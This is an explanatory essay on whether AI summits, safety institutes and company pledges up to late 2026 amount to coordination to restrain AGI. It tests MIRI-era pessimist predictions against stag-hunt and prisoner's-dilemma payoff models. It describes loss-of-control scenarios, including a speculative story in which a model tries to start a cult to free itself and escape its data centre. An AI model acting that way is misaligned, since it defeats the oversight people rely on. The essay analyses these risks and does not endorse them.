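# Whether AI summits, safety institutes and voluntary promises count as coordination to restrain AGI

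## The prediction and the events that test it

Coordination pessimism is the view that states and companies will not jointly restrain the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in time to prevent a catastrophe. Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their makers intend, held this view before 2023. Several later events seem to conflict with it. Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, and some founded safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models but usually cannot block a release. Companies signed safety promises, and in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said that development should slow down. But as of early December 2026, no government has set a legally enforceable limit on how capable an AI system may be.

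Whether the researchers were right depends on the claim. The United States and China had both signed a declaration on AI safety by the end of 2023, so anyone who expected governments to ignore the danger was wrong. The prediction that there would be no enforceable cap on AI by the end of 2026 has held so far. But the full claim includes the words "in time to prevent a catastrophe", and events have not settled that part, since the catastrophe has not happened and the time has not run out. The summits and promises can still make the claim more or less believable, but it is hard to say by how much, because pessimists can reply that they expected talk without limits.

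### AGI and the case for restraining it

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond people, but American documents may now use the term more broadly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 directing the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. An American "super intelligence" agreement may therefore concern AI of any kind, and readers who take the name literally will think governments have agreed to far more than they have.

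The worry about superintelligence is older than the current companies' products. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the public argument to 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the risk. The argument is that developers keep a system in check by understanding what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. A system much more capable than its developers could act in ways they cannot follow, so they might miss an error or notice it too late to stop the system. If the system's aims also differed from theirs, they would have no reliable way to regain control.

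Leaders of the companies that build these systems now make much the same argument. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a 30 November post that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu's account of its leaked prospectus. Another concern is recursive self-improvement, in which models develop better versions of themselves without human help. That could leave people less time to notice a problem and react.

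Many people have doubted the danger from AGI. Ritchie and his co-authors recount that a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were far more mundane than superintelligent machines. In September 2026, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for what he saw as exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Most of the prediction concerns what states and companies will do about the danger, so that part can be judged without settling this dispute. The dispute still affects their behaviour, since a government that thinks the danger imaginary has little reason to give anything up.

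### Why one developer's restraint may fail

If the danger comes from the first system to pass some level of capability, whoever builds it, then it arrives when the fastest developer reaches that level. A developer that stops while its rivals continue may change who builds the system without much changing when it is built, and it puts itself at a disadvantage. In the opinion article *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argues that a company with a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind them, so voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. He thinks the same holds for countries, and calls the effort "symbolic at best" if the United States accepts guardrails while China and Europe follow other rules or none.

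An invented example shows how the incentives work. Two equally strong companies each choose to race or hold back. Winning outright is worth 100 to a company and an even split is worth 50, while a company that holds back against a racing rival gets nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both hold back and 20% if either one races. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of D. The table gives one company's average outcome.

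| This company's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 47.5 − 0.05D | −0.2D |
| Race | 80 − 0.2D | 40 − 0.2D |

If the rival races, this company does better by racing too. The advantage is 40 however large D is, because the 20% risk is there either way. If the rival holds back, holding back too is better only when 47.5 − 0.05D is greater than 80 − 0.2D, which happens once D exceeds about 217, a little over twice the value of winning. So a company that fears catastrophe enough will hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race if it expects its rival to race. A company that fears catastrophe less will race in both cases.

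That difference affects how much a promise can help. The fearful company mainly lacks assurance that its rival will also hold back, and a public statement or an outside inspector might provide some. Assurance doesn't change the less fearful company's choice, so someone has to change the payoffs. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that the gain from breaking any agreement on superintelligence could be so large that the agreement would be unstable. He proposes a public understanding that whoever breaks it should lose more than they gained, which would lower the 80 in the table. Someone would still have to be strong enough to punish the winner of the race. Manheim suggests that the agreement would specify how a future superintelligence should respond to the breach that created it, which helps only if that system turns out to be roughly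 well disposed.

The example leaves out a good deal, including differences in strength between real companies. A developer with a long lead could slow down somewhat, still arrive first, and so delay the dangerous date by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but they compete with one another, two of them have been heading for very large stock offerings, and the White House does not want the country to lose its edge over China. Their proposals therefore rely on rivals acting together and, to an extent, on government regulation.

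Fauchet and Amodei both find hope in the history of nuclear weapons. Fauchet notes that no country has used one in war since 1945, but that is a precedent for restraint in use by countries that had already built the weapons, and AGI pessimists worry about AGI being built. Amodei's comparison with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles is closer, since those treaties limited what each side could have, though only after both sides already had a great many.

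### The events in order

- November 2023: the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: governments meet again in Seoul, where AI companies make safety commitments.
- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris, and the US and UK decline to sign its declaration.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- 12 September 2026: leaders of the biggest AI companies endorse a slower pace of development.
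- 25 September 2026: the White House announces a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign a safety accord at the White House.

Ritchie and his co-authors count 27 countries at Bletchley. The UK illustrates the wider puzzle on a small scale, because it convened the first summit and set up an AI Safety Institute but did not regulate the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2024 a new government promised to do so, but it had not done it when Ritchie and his co-authors were writing in 2025. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit the early summits with securing concrete commitments from governments and companies, but describe the series as improvised and recommend a more formal structure.

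The Times of Israel reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, in September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, agreed with him. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies came round to putting safety ahead of growth within nine hours. This was a surprise for anyone who had expected companies never to say such a thing. But the companies had only made statements, and by the logic of the table each had reason to wait and see whether the others meant it.

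Governments moved in more than one direction in the same weeks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a first dialogue between the two countries while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The 25 September announcement came at the end of a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the new channel or what notice each side would owe the other. The White House said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a notice of the same agreement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

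Talks continued into November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment covers how armed forces use AI, and both countries could keep it fully while building AGI as fast as they can.

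### Soft cooperation, binding limits and restraint

Arguments over this record often go wrong because people use "coordination" for quite different things. Three terms help to keep them apart.

Soft cooperation covers joint declarations, shared testing, exchanges of information and voluntary promises that carry no legal penalty. Under the White House accord, for example, tech companies agreed to run internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty under the accord.

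A binding limit is a legally enforceable rule that forbids or caps the development or deployment of AI beyond some point. One example would be a law against building superintelligence, which Miotti (2026) calls for in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. A binding duty only to test or report is not a binding limit, because a developer can meet it and then build whatever it likes. The signatories of the White House accord acknowledged that its steps might later become law. If Congress enacted those steps unchanged, the United States would have compulsory audits but no binding limit.

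Amodei, in proposals summarised by ABC News, considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement. He expects that getting rival states to agree to test models before release would be harder, and that a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest to get. A ban on making biological weapons would leave developers free to build AGI for everything else, and a testing treaty would leave them free to continue towards AGI after each test. The speed limit would be a binding limit on the development that worries the pessimists, if states wrote it into enforceable law.

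Restraint means that a developer or state does less than it otherwise would, or does it later. If a company would normally release a finished model in March but waits until September because its rivals have agreed to wait too, that is restraint, with or without a law. Other kinds of delay can look similar. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". In the same month, by Basu's account, the company presented products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. Postponing a share sale may ease the pressure from investors, but it does not by itself make any model weaker or delay its release.

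Restraint is much harder to observe than a signature or a statute, because it depends on what a company would have done otherwise. A legally binding cap restrains nobody if it is set far above anything that anyone plans to build. Even without a law, a voluntary pause would restrain companies a great deal if all the leading ones kept it.

An assessment has to start with the prediction in the pessimists' own words, because a vague prediction fits any outcome. The next step is to define which events would count as coordination to restrain AGI. This has to happen before anyone weighs the events, or people will choose the standard that gives the answer they already favour. The summits, institutes and company promises are worth examining in detail only after that, along with whether soft measures tend to become law. The last step is to estimate how probable this record would be if the pessimists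 were right and how probable if they were wrong, and to use the ratio to decide how far to change one's mind.

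## Write down what the pessimists predicted

Coordination pessimism combines four predictions, and different events would refute each one. The predictions appear in essays, posts and a published chat from 2017 to 2022.

- A: Governments and the public will not take the danger seriously in time.
- B: Governments may talk about the danger, but they will not agree on binding limits in time.
- C: Even a coalition of major governments could not stop someone else from building AGI.
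- D: Warning incidents, in which AI does visible harm short of a catastrophe, will not change this.

People can hold one of these without the others. If the United States and China agreed on an enforceable cap, B would be wrong, but C could still be right, because a developer elsewhere might build AGI anyway. C and D are also conditional, so nobody can test C directly until major governments try to stop AGI, or D until an incident occurs.

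Most of the statements come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, who ran it at the time. MIRI is a small American non-profit that took up alignment early. Both were very influential, but they did not speak for all alignment researchers, and some of the best objections came from people who shared their worry about AGI.

### 2017: no agreed warning

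The usual source for claim A is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let a room fill with smoke while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

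Yudkowsky predicted that no sign would convince everyone that AGI was ten, five or two years off. "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm," he wrote. "Period." He expected AI systems to keep doing impressive things, but thought people would always be able to argue about what each one meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, the main lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. Insiders misjudge timing too. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. If the public did panic, Yudkowsky expected it to be over "relatively trivial dangers".

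This is narrower than claim A. The essay is aimed at people who put off alignment work until the signs are clearer, and little of it is about governments. A government can take a danger seriously without knowing when it will arrive, as it does when it builds flood defences. A summit on AI safety therefore counts against claim A but does not refute the essay. Refuting it would require nearly everyone to agree, before anyone had built AGI, that it was close.

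One passage does read like a forecast of the present. Yudkowsky imagined that when AGI needed only one last piece, the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles arguing that people should worry about problems like biased loan systems, rather than the end of all life. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman published a warning that AI might pass beyond human control, which is close to the opposite. The scenario was a poor guess, but Yudkowsky had said that he made it up to be concrete and that it was implausibly specific.

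The essay also gives the general reason for claim D, which Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords that anyone can read. He argues that this country won't fix the problem properly after the next leak, because a country able to do that would never have set up such a system. In his view, an organisation that gets most things right can learn from a shock, but one that fails in many ways at once will go on failing. This is a rule of thumb with thin support. Apart from the passwords, he mainly offers his experience of donors who promised to give next year and then said the same thing a year later.

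### 2021 and 2022: a coalition could only delay AGI

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions online from invited, mostly anonymous participants, and MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on 11 November. One asked whether he was gloomy for technical or social reasons. He said technical. He argued that even if people cooperated far better than they do, a handful of projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later. He thought a handful of major governments could not prevent it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

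The participant objected that this sounded like humanity as a whole failing to coordinate. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but that Earth would never do that. "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem," he wrote in MIRI's transcript. He could call the problem technical only because he had ruled out coordination on the scale that would solve it. Someone who thinks a worldwide halt is achievable could accept the rest of his argument and call the problem political.

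Claim C depends on the technology spreading. In Yudkowsky's scenario, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds AGI first and another company follows about a year later. Both might hold back. About a year after that, the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. China and Russia might sensibly decide not to run their stolen copies, while France hands its copy to three French companies. Every holder then has to hold back. If each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would is 81% with two holders but only 35% with ten.

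Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, makes the claim more exact. He predicted that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argued that weaker and weaker developers can reach the same point because the chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If all the powerful developers hold back together, that "just delays this time limit", unless progress in both hardware and software comes to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". He concluded that whoever builds AGI first must use it for a "pivotal act", one action drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example was destroying the world's AI chips, though he said he did not advocate it.

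The value of a delay depends on its length, which depends on whom a coalition restrains and how fast costs fall. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first dangerous system costs $27 billion to build and the cost falls by two thirds every year. A coalition that restrains everyone able to spend more than $1 billion gains three years before an outsider can afford to build one. If the coalition also slows progress, so that the cost only halves each year, it gains nearly five. So a coalition could gain years without halting all progress on Earth. Yudkowsky's own remarks support this, because he complained in the 2021 chat that leading laboratories shorten the time left for everybody whenever they publish their methods. If those laboratories stopped publishing them, the others would probably catch up more slowly.

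In the preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky wrote that some leading people, "say at Deepmind and Anthropic", would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was gloomy about what would happen once the technology had spread further. The researcher Andrew Critch prompted him to add that such gloom can be self-fulfilling, since people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, a possibility Yudkowsky had already allowed for in 2021.

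Claim B is harder to find in Yudkowsky's writing than claim C. He suggested in the chat that national security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that running stolen AGI code was as bad as a full nuclear launch, and that companies with AGI might agree not to race. He then added, "I'm not sure I believe these things can be done in real life". He expressed strong doubt but made no prediction about treaties or laws.

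Another participant asked Yudkowsky about spreading fear of AGI research to make every project harder. Yudkowsky doubted that a delay of three months or two years would be worth the lost goodwill, and thought officials might use the fear as a reason to race: "We must have Our AGI first". So he could imagine governments taking AI very seriously and making matters worse. A participant pointed out that public dislike of genetically modifying humans had surely slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the reaction had blocked good uses along with bad ones and had driven the science to other countries. Those harms may be a good reason not to stir up fear, but they don't show that fear fails to slow research.

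### 2022: warning shots and forgotten incidents

Soares made the fullest case for claim D in 2022, when he argued that warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much. His main evidence was that governments had not banned risky virus research even after the COVID-19 pandemic. He had told colleagues in early 2021 that if the world could not coordinate on such a ban, it would not coordinate on AI, where the commercial interests are far larger and the danger is more abstract. His comparison of the commercial interests and the danger is also the clearest statement of claim B from anyone at MIRI.

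Soares considered two replies. The first was that governments might only need to do something small and imprecise, a reply he said he did not really understand. The second was that advisers who worry about these risks are still young and will have more influence by the next shock. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but thought anyone relying on it needed to explain why the sensible voices would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021. He qualified his prediction with "probably" and gave no figure.

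Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gave a different reason for expecting B. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes him as saying that regulation to slow AGI research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like what research brings, such as jobs and cures. He thought the attempt would also turn AI researchers against the people who worry about safety. His argument doesn't assume that anyone is incompetent, so it would apply even to a government that understood the danger fairly well.

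Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) put B and D into a story. During the 2020s, overworked officials cannot pass any "foundational legislation" on AI because they are busy with scams, security problems and lawsuits. Companies can move to whichever country offers the best terms. AI safety gets caught up in party politics, and lawmakers pass a law meant to make developers check their models for basic failures only after loading it with unrelated causes. Later someone uses an AI model to design a virus that kills about a thousand people. Another model tries to start a cult that would free it, then tries to escape from its data centre. The news is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill in the 2010s".

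Hobbhahn offered this as speculation and said he was not confident in the details. Still, the story gives a decade in which to check claim B, which the MIRI texts do not. In April 2023 he added that he now expected AI to develop faster than in the story, and much of what he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. One reader thought the comparison with oil spills was wrong because people understand oil spills and do not expect each one to lead to many more, but would fear another incident if a new and fast-improving technology caused harm.

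### Objections from the same period

In her December 2022 essay, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. They had been willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they dismissed coordination as a fantasy. She asked them to judge both projects by the same standard.

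Her first argument is that societies often hold back valuable technologies. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Many countries have barely pursued cloning, apparently without any explicit agreement. These examples count against the idea behind B that nobody gives up a profitable technology. They count less against C, because a little cheating on cloning would not endanger everybody, whereas a little cheating on AGI might.

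She then looks at whether fear of a rival is a good reason to race. In one of her models, two sides each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If either side builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. If the world survives and only one side has built, that side takes the other's ten units. With a 50% chance of doom, building alone is worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if neither side builds. But if the other side builds, building too is worth −6 and holding back is worth −10, so each side does best by copying the other. The same holds for any chance of doom between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each side should build whatever the other does, and above 90% neither should. She says the numbers are arbitrary, but they show that a pessimist who thinks AGI would almost certainly kill everyone has little reason to describe the situation as a race that each country wants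 to win.

Grace also disputes the idea that delay is pointless. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go into solving the problem. Public opinion and relations between countries can also change a good deal in a year. She criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all, and her criticism applies to claim C as Yudkowsky used it. Even if he is right that a coalition would gain only two years, those years could still decide the outcome.

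She made one guess that can be checked against later events. She thought that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence for it. She concluded that trying to slow AI deserved serious thought, and was only tentatively in favour of attempting it in the near term. She did not predict that governments would agree on a cap, so the absence of one in 2026 doesn't refute her.

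Some readers of Soares's argument replied with cases in which governments had acted. One listed the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of computer systems before 2000, the American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War, and the tracking of asteroids. This reader thought the response to a shock depends on factors such as whether the danger affects decision-makers personally and whether they have a workable plan ready. A defender of Soares answered that AGI was harder than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever had. In a related discussion, somebody pointed to the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. That large and costly policy is good evidence against claim A, but it hardly counts against B because one country imposed it on a rival.

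A reply to *AGI Ruin* noted that many other alignment researchers disagreed about how AI would develop. They expected that no single project would get far ahead and that there would be plenty of early evidence of trouble, perhaps including smaller disasters. On that view there would be time to improve oversight and spread good practice, so the response to early incidents would matter enormously. If claim D were true, this more hopeful view would be much less convincing.

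### What would count against each claim by the end of 2026

None of the MIRI texts gives a date by which governments will have failed to coordinate, or a probability that they will fail. Soares's figure of about 85% in the transcript's preface is his probability that AGI arrives by 2070. The few numbers on society's response came from commenters. One, reporting another person's view, put the hope of sane government behaviour on AGI at perhaps 10%. Another linked to a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The table's observations are therefore a reconstruction that the pessimists did not agree to in advance.

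| Claim | Deadline or probability in the texts | What would count against it by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: governments and the public will not take the danger seriously in time | No calendar date or probability | Governments of countries with leading developers officially treat loss of control over AI as a serious danger and put money and staff into it |
| B: no binding limits in time | None from MIRI; Hobbhahn's story covers the 2020s | An enforceable cap on frontier development takes effect in a country with a leading developer |
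| C: a coalition could not stop outsiders | Others catch up within three months to two years; no probability | Major governments hold their own developers back, and no outsider catches up within two years |
| D: incidents will not change this | No date or probability from Soares; 7% by 2028 in a market about researchers' attitudes | After an incident, a government adopts a binding limit, or leading developers delay a system because of it |

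An enforceable cap in 2026 would have been strong evidence against B, but the lack of one is only mild evidence for B, because governments could still act in 2027. The evidence is stronger the sooner AGI arrives, since a year without a cap uses up half the remaining time if AGI is two years away, but only a twentieth if it is twenty years away.

Claim C has had no direct test, because no coalition has tried. The gap between the leading developers and those behind them is an indirect test. If several developers keep matching the leader within two years, the technology is spreading roughly as Yudkowsky described. If the gap grows to five or ten years, a coalition of the leaders could gain far more time than he allowed for. This test is imperfect, since outsiders may be relying on methods that the leaders published. The incidents of 2026 are a real test of claim D, as long as people look at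 what governments and companies did afterwards as well as at the headlines.

The easier of two scoring mistakes is to judge all four claims by the weakest one. Someone might quote the line about the fire alarm, point to the summit at Bletchley Park, and conclude that the pessimists were wrong about coordination. Critics argued in 2023 that the world was paying far more attention than these writers had assumed. They had a point about claim A, but a government can pay attention for years without limiting anything.

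The other mistake is to rewrite the prediction once the outcome is known. The record only partly supports a pessimist who now says that everyone at MIRI expected talk but no limits. Yudkowsky did warn in 2021 that officials might exploit public fear, but in 2022 he complained that few organisations even realised they should produce a pretend plan for appearances' sake. That does not sound like someone who foresaw a series of summits and many company safety policies. In his 2017 essay, he observed that the signs that mattered look obvious afterwards, although people at the time could not pick them out. The same applies to remembering one's own forecasts. Openly changing one's mind, as MIRI later did, is different because it leaves the original prediction in place for others to score.

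## Decide what would count as coordination to restrain

Two governments can sign the same declaration because each gave something up, or because they already wanted the same thing. Political scientists studying treaties on tariffs, currencies and missiles had to tell these cases apart long before the first AI summit. Their work provides most of what we need for a fair test.

### Cooperation means changing course

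In *After Hegemony*, a study of how states manage the world economy, Keohane (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. In harmony, each state pursues its own interests and happens to help the others reach their goals, so no state has to adjust its policies. In discord, governments see one another's policies as obstacles and do not adjust their own. Cooperation occurs when governments adjust their policies to what others want, or seem likely to want, and the others find this useful.

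Suppose Britain and the United States each decide, for their own reasons, to test whether new AI models can help people make biological weapons. A joint statement announcing both programmes would describe harmony. If Britain then changed its tests so that the two countries could compare results, that would be cooperation, but neither country would build any less AI because of it. Coordination to restrain AGI requires at least two parties that could advance AGI to do less to advance it, or to do so later, because of what they see the others doing or expect them to do.

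Under Keohane's definition, governments can cooperate without negotiating, for example when one changes a policy to spare another some harm. They can also cooperate while threatening each other, since he thinks cooperation arises only where policies conflict or might conflict. Hostility between the United States and China therefore doesn't rule out cooperation. But governments can fail to cooperate even when they share an interest. Freer trade can benefit every country, yet governments quarrel over it because some domestic industries lose. A shared interest in surviving AGI could likewise fail to produce cooperation if the people who would lose from a slowdown have political influence.

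Keohane also warns against judging single acts apart from their context, because each one affects what people expect next. On that view, an empty declaration could still matter by making a firmer promise easier to reach. It seems fairest to give credit only once the firmer promise is made, because otherwise any declaration could count as progress.

### When talk is enough

Whether promises can produce restraint depends on what each side gains by breaking them. In this example, the two invented AI companies face the same prizes and chances of catastrophe as before, and each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 300. Each cell below lists this company's average outcome first and its rival's second.

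| Stag hunt | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 32.5, 32.5 | −60, 20 |
| Race | 20, −60 | −20, −20 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each company does best by copying the other, so they can get stuck racing, where each gets −20, even though each would prefer that both hold back.

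A company should hold back only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 92.5p − 60 on average and racing is worth 40p − 20, so holding back is better once p passes about 76%. A company that is 60% confident will race, but a conversation, an inspection or a public promise that raises its confidence to 80% will lead it to hold back without any threat. If each company counted a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, it would need only slightly more than 25% confidence.

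Talk can still fail because a company that intends to race benefits if its rival holds back, which gives it a reason to promise restraint falsely. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls such announcements, which are easy to make and probably empty, cheap talk. He also cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players had to invest together to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. Developers face a similar problem because nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would escape control.

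Now suppose each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of only 100.

| Prisoner's dilemma | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 42.5, 42.5 | −20, 60 |
| Race | 60, −20 | 20, 20 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies will race and get 20 each, although each would get 42.5 if both held back. Even a company that is certain its rival will hold back gains 17.5 by racing, so an honest conversation wouldn't help. A penalty of more than 17.5 for racing would turn the situation into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 40 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalties would have to be twice as large.

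Arthur Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) draws a similar line, but it uses "coordination" more narrowly than people who write about AI do. In Stein's sense, coordination solves problems in which everyone wants to avoid the same result, such as a collision, but may disagree about how. A convention like a traffic light is enough, because a driver who ignores it is immediately in danger. Collaboration solves problems in which each party gains by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so it requires some way to detect cheating and secure compliance. Stein treats cases like the stag hunt separately, since parties who all prefer the same outcome may need only assurance about one another's preferences. In his terms, most proposals for coordination on AGI are proposals for assurance or collaboration.

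Stein also considers mixed cases, in which one party would cheat regardless and the other only in response. If one of the invented companies counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and the other as a loss of 300, the less worried company will race whatever the other does, and the more worried one will race because its rival does. A single capable developer that isn't worried can therefore undo restraint among others that are worried. An agreement in a mixed case would have to restrain one party and reassure the other, so Stein expects its terms to differ between them.

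### Which game AGI resembles

People disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning, how likely a race is to cause one, and what leaders believe about both. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the race is a stag hunt instead. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it alone, that side gains W if it keeps control, and both sides lose D if it doesn't. The race is a stag hunt if the chance of losing control is above W ÷ (W + D). This threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W. The harm from losing to a rival does not affect the threshold, which comes from comparing building alone with nobody building.

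The harm of losing to a rival does affect how much assurance each side needs, and near the line both sides need a lot. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing to a rival is exactly as bad as winning is good. With an 11% chance of doom, a side should hold back only if it is about 90% sure that the other will. With a 20% chance, it needs to be only 44% sure, or 62% sure if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. So leaders who put the chance of doom slightly above 10% could be in a stag hunt and still race. The post's author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

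*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) takes the opposite view. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint eventually becomes worthwhile because the damage is visible, the stock shrinks, and other fleets can punish a cheat next season. A lead in AGI may grow, rivals can't easily see each other's progress, and there may be only one round. Nuclear rivals could also retaliate after an attack, whereas a country that loses the race to superintelligence may have no way to hit back. The post accepts that if a racer can't expect to control what it builds, the prize disappears and the situation tends towards a stag hunt. The two posts therefore differ more over what leaders believe than over the theory.

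Work on states shows the same division. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger makes a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. He finds that surprise weapons and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse, but that shared existential risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

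*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how both views could be right under different conditions. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, then varies how much two states fear that catastrophe and how far one is ahead. When the states are nearly level and not very afraid, both race. With more fear they can reach a stag hunt, and with enough fear each stops whatever the other does. In another case, which neither table shows, the leading state stops out of fear and the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain.

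Roussel and his co-authors think there is little room for a pause now but that the room is growing, citing expert statements and opinion polls as evidence of rising fear. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. More importantly, public opinion polls are weak evidence of what a head of government would give up.

The fact that countries are racing doesn't show whether talk could stop them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by it on average, and concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in the stag hunt above, two companies can also race for an average of −20 each, and both would stop if they trusted each other. A developer's response to good evidence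 that its rivals have stopped would be more revealing. If the developer carries on, talk would not have been enough to stop it.

Katja Grace argued in 2022 that slowing AI deserved serious thought. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she asks why coordinating to do so should be hard. She names four people who say AI poses a huge danger while they build it: Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. She doubts that a mutual pause would fail if these four wanted one. They are rich, clever and powerful, and she thinks they could work out how to check compliance and win over the other people they needed. One of those people is China's leader, and she asks whether he is really beyond reach or indifferent to a danger to his own country.

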